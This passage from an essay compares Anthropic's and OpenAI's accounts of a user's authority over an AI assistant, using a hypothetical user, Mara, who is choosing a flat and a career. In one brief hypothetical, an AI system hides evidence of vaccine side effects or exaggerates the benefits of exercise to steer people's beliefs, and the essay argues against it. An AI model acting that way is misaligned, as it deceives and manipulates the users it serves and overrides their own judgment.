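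If a developer puts Mara in semi-ideal conditions, she answers after a great deal of reading and thinking, which may change her too. The change is smaller than turning her into Mara+, but someone still has to decide what she reads first, which facts are relevant and when she has had enough time. These decisions may hardly matter when she is choosing between two flats, but when she is choosing between her present job and nursing, two equally careful briefings could leave her wanting different lives.

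Tarsney intended the test to limit what AI systems may do to people, and opposes letting them act paternalistically. A paternalistic system might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are safe, or exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get them moving. To permit this, someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people, and Tarsney thinks developers and regulators would in effect be promoting their own beliefs and values. So if Mara would choose C under semi-ideal conditions but actually chooses B, the test gives the assistant a reason to show her what she has missed, but doesn't permit it to book C.

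### How Anthropic and OpenAI describe the user's authority

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard is closest to the semi-ideal test because it concerns a hypothetical verdict, but the document does not specify how much the person would know or how long she would reflect. It also applies the standard only to reliance on Claude, and does not suggest that a reflective verdict should replace a user's decisions in general.

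Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should avoid making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the way the user asked. Claude's opinion can give the user a reason to reconsider, but the user still has the authority to decide.

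Other passages resemble the other two tests. If a user has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take this into account when deciding how much to do for her, which gives weight to what she asked for in advance. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", which resembles endorsement afterwards. But Bob could feel better off after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Askell and colleagues guard against this by appealing to humanity's accumulated wisdom, which treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. This protects people better than relying on their own satisfaction would, but it is partly a substantive standard, because it rules out some kinds of influence even for people who would be glad of them.

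OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users direct a model's work within limits set by OpenAI and developers. One of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

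This is closest to approval in advance, since the user gives the directions and the model works within them. But OpenAI also wants the user to give those directions with better understanding. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, similarly aimed to help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them toward an agenda. The word "best" leaves some room for the semi-ideal test, because Mara might make a better decision of her own if she had more information.

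The revised Spec also covers how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what people intend. An old message about noisy neighbors could help an assistant understand Mara's request. It could also mislead the assistant if she has since bought earplugs and stopped caring about noise, so the assistant should let her correct its understanding.

Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models may not behave as *Claude's Constitution* and the Model Spec describe. The online edition of *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude might not always live up to its ideals, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

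Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Mara's refusal could be a more useful example. She understood the case for nursing and turned it down, and the assistant has good reason to think she will regret it. Under either company's approach, the assistant could tell her so once and then help her rent flat B.
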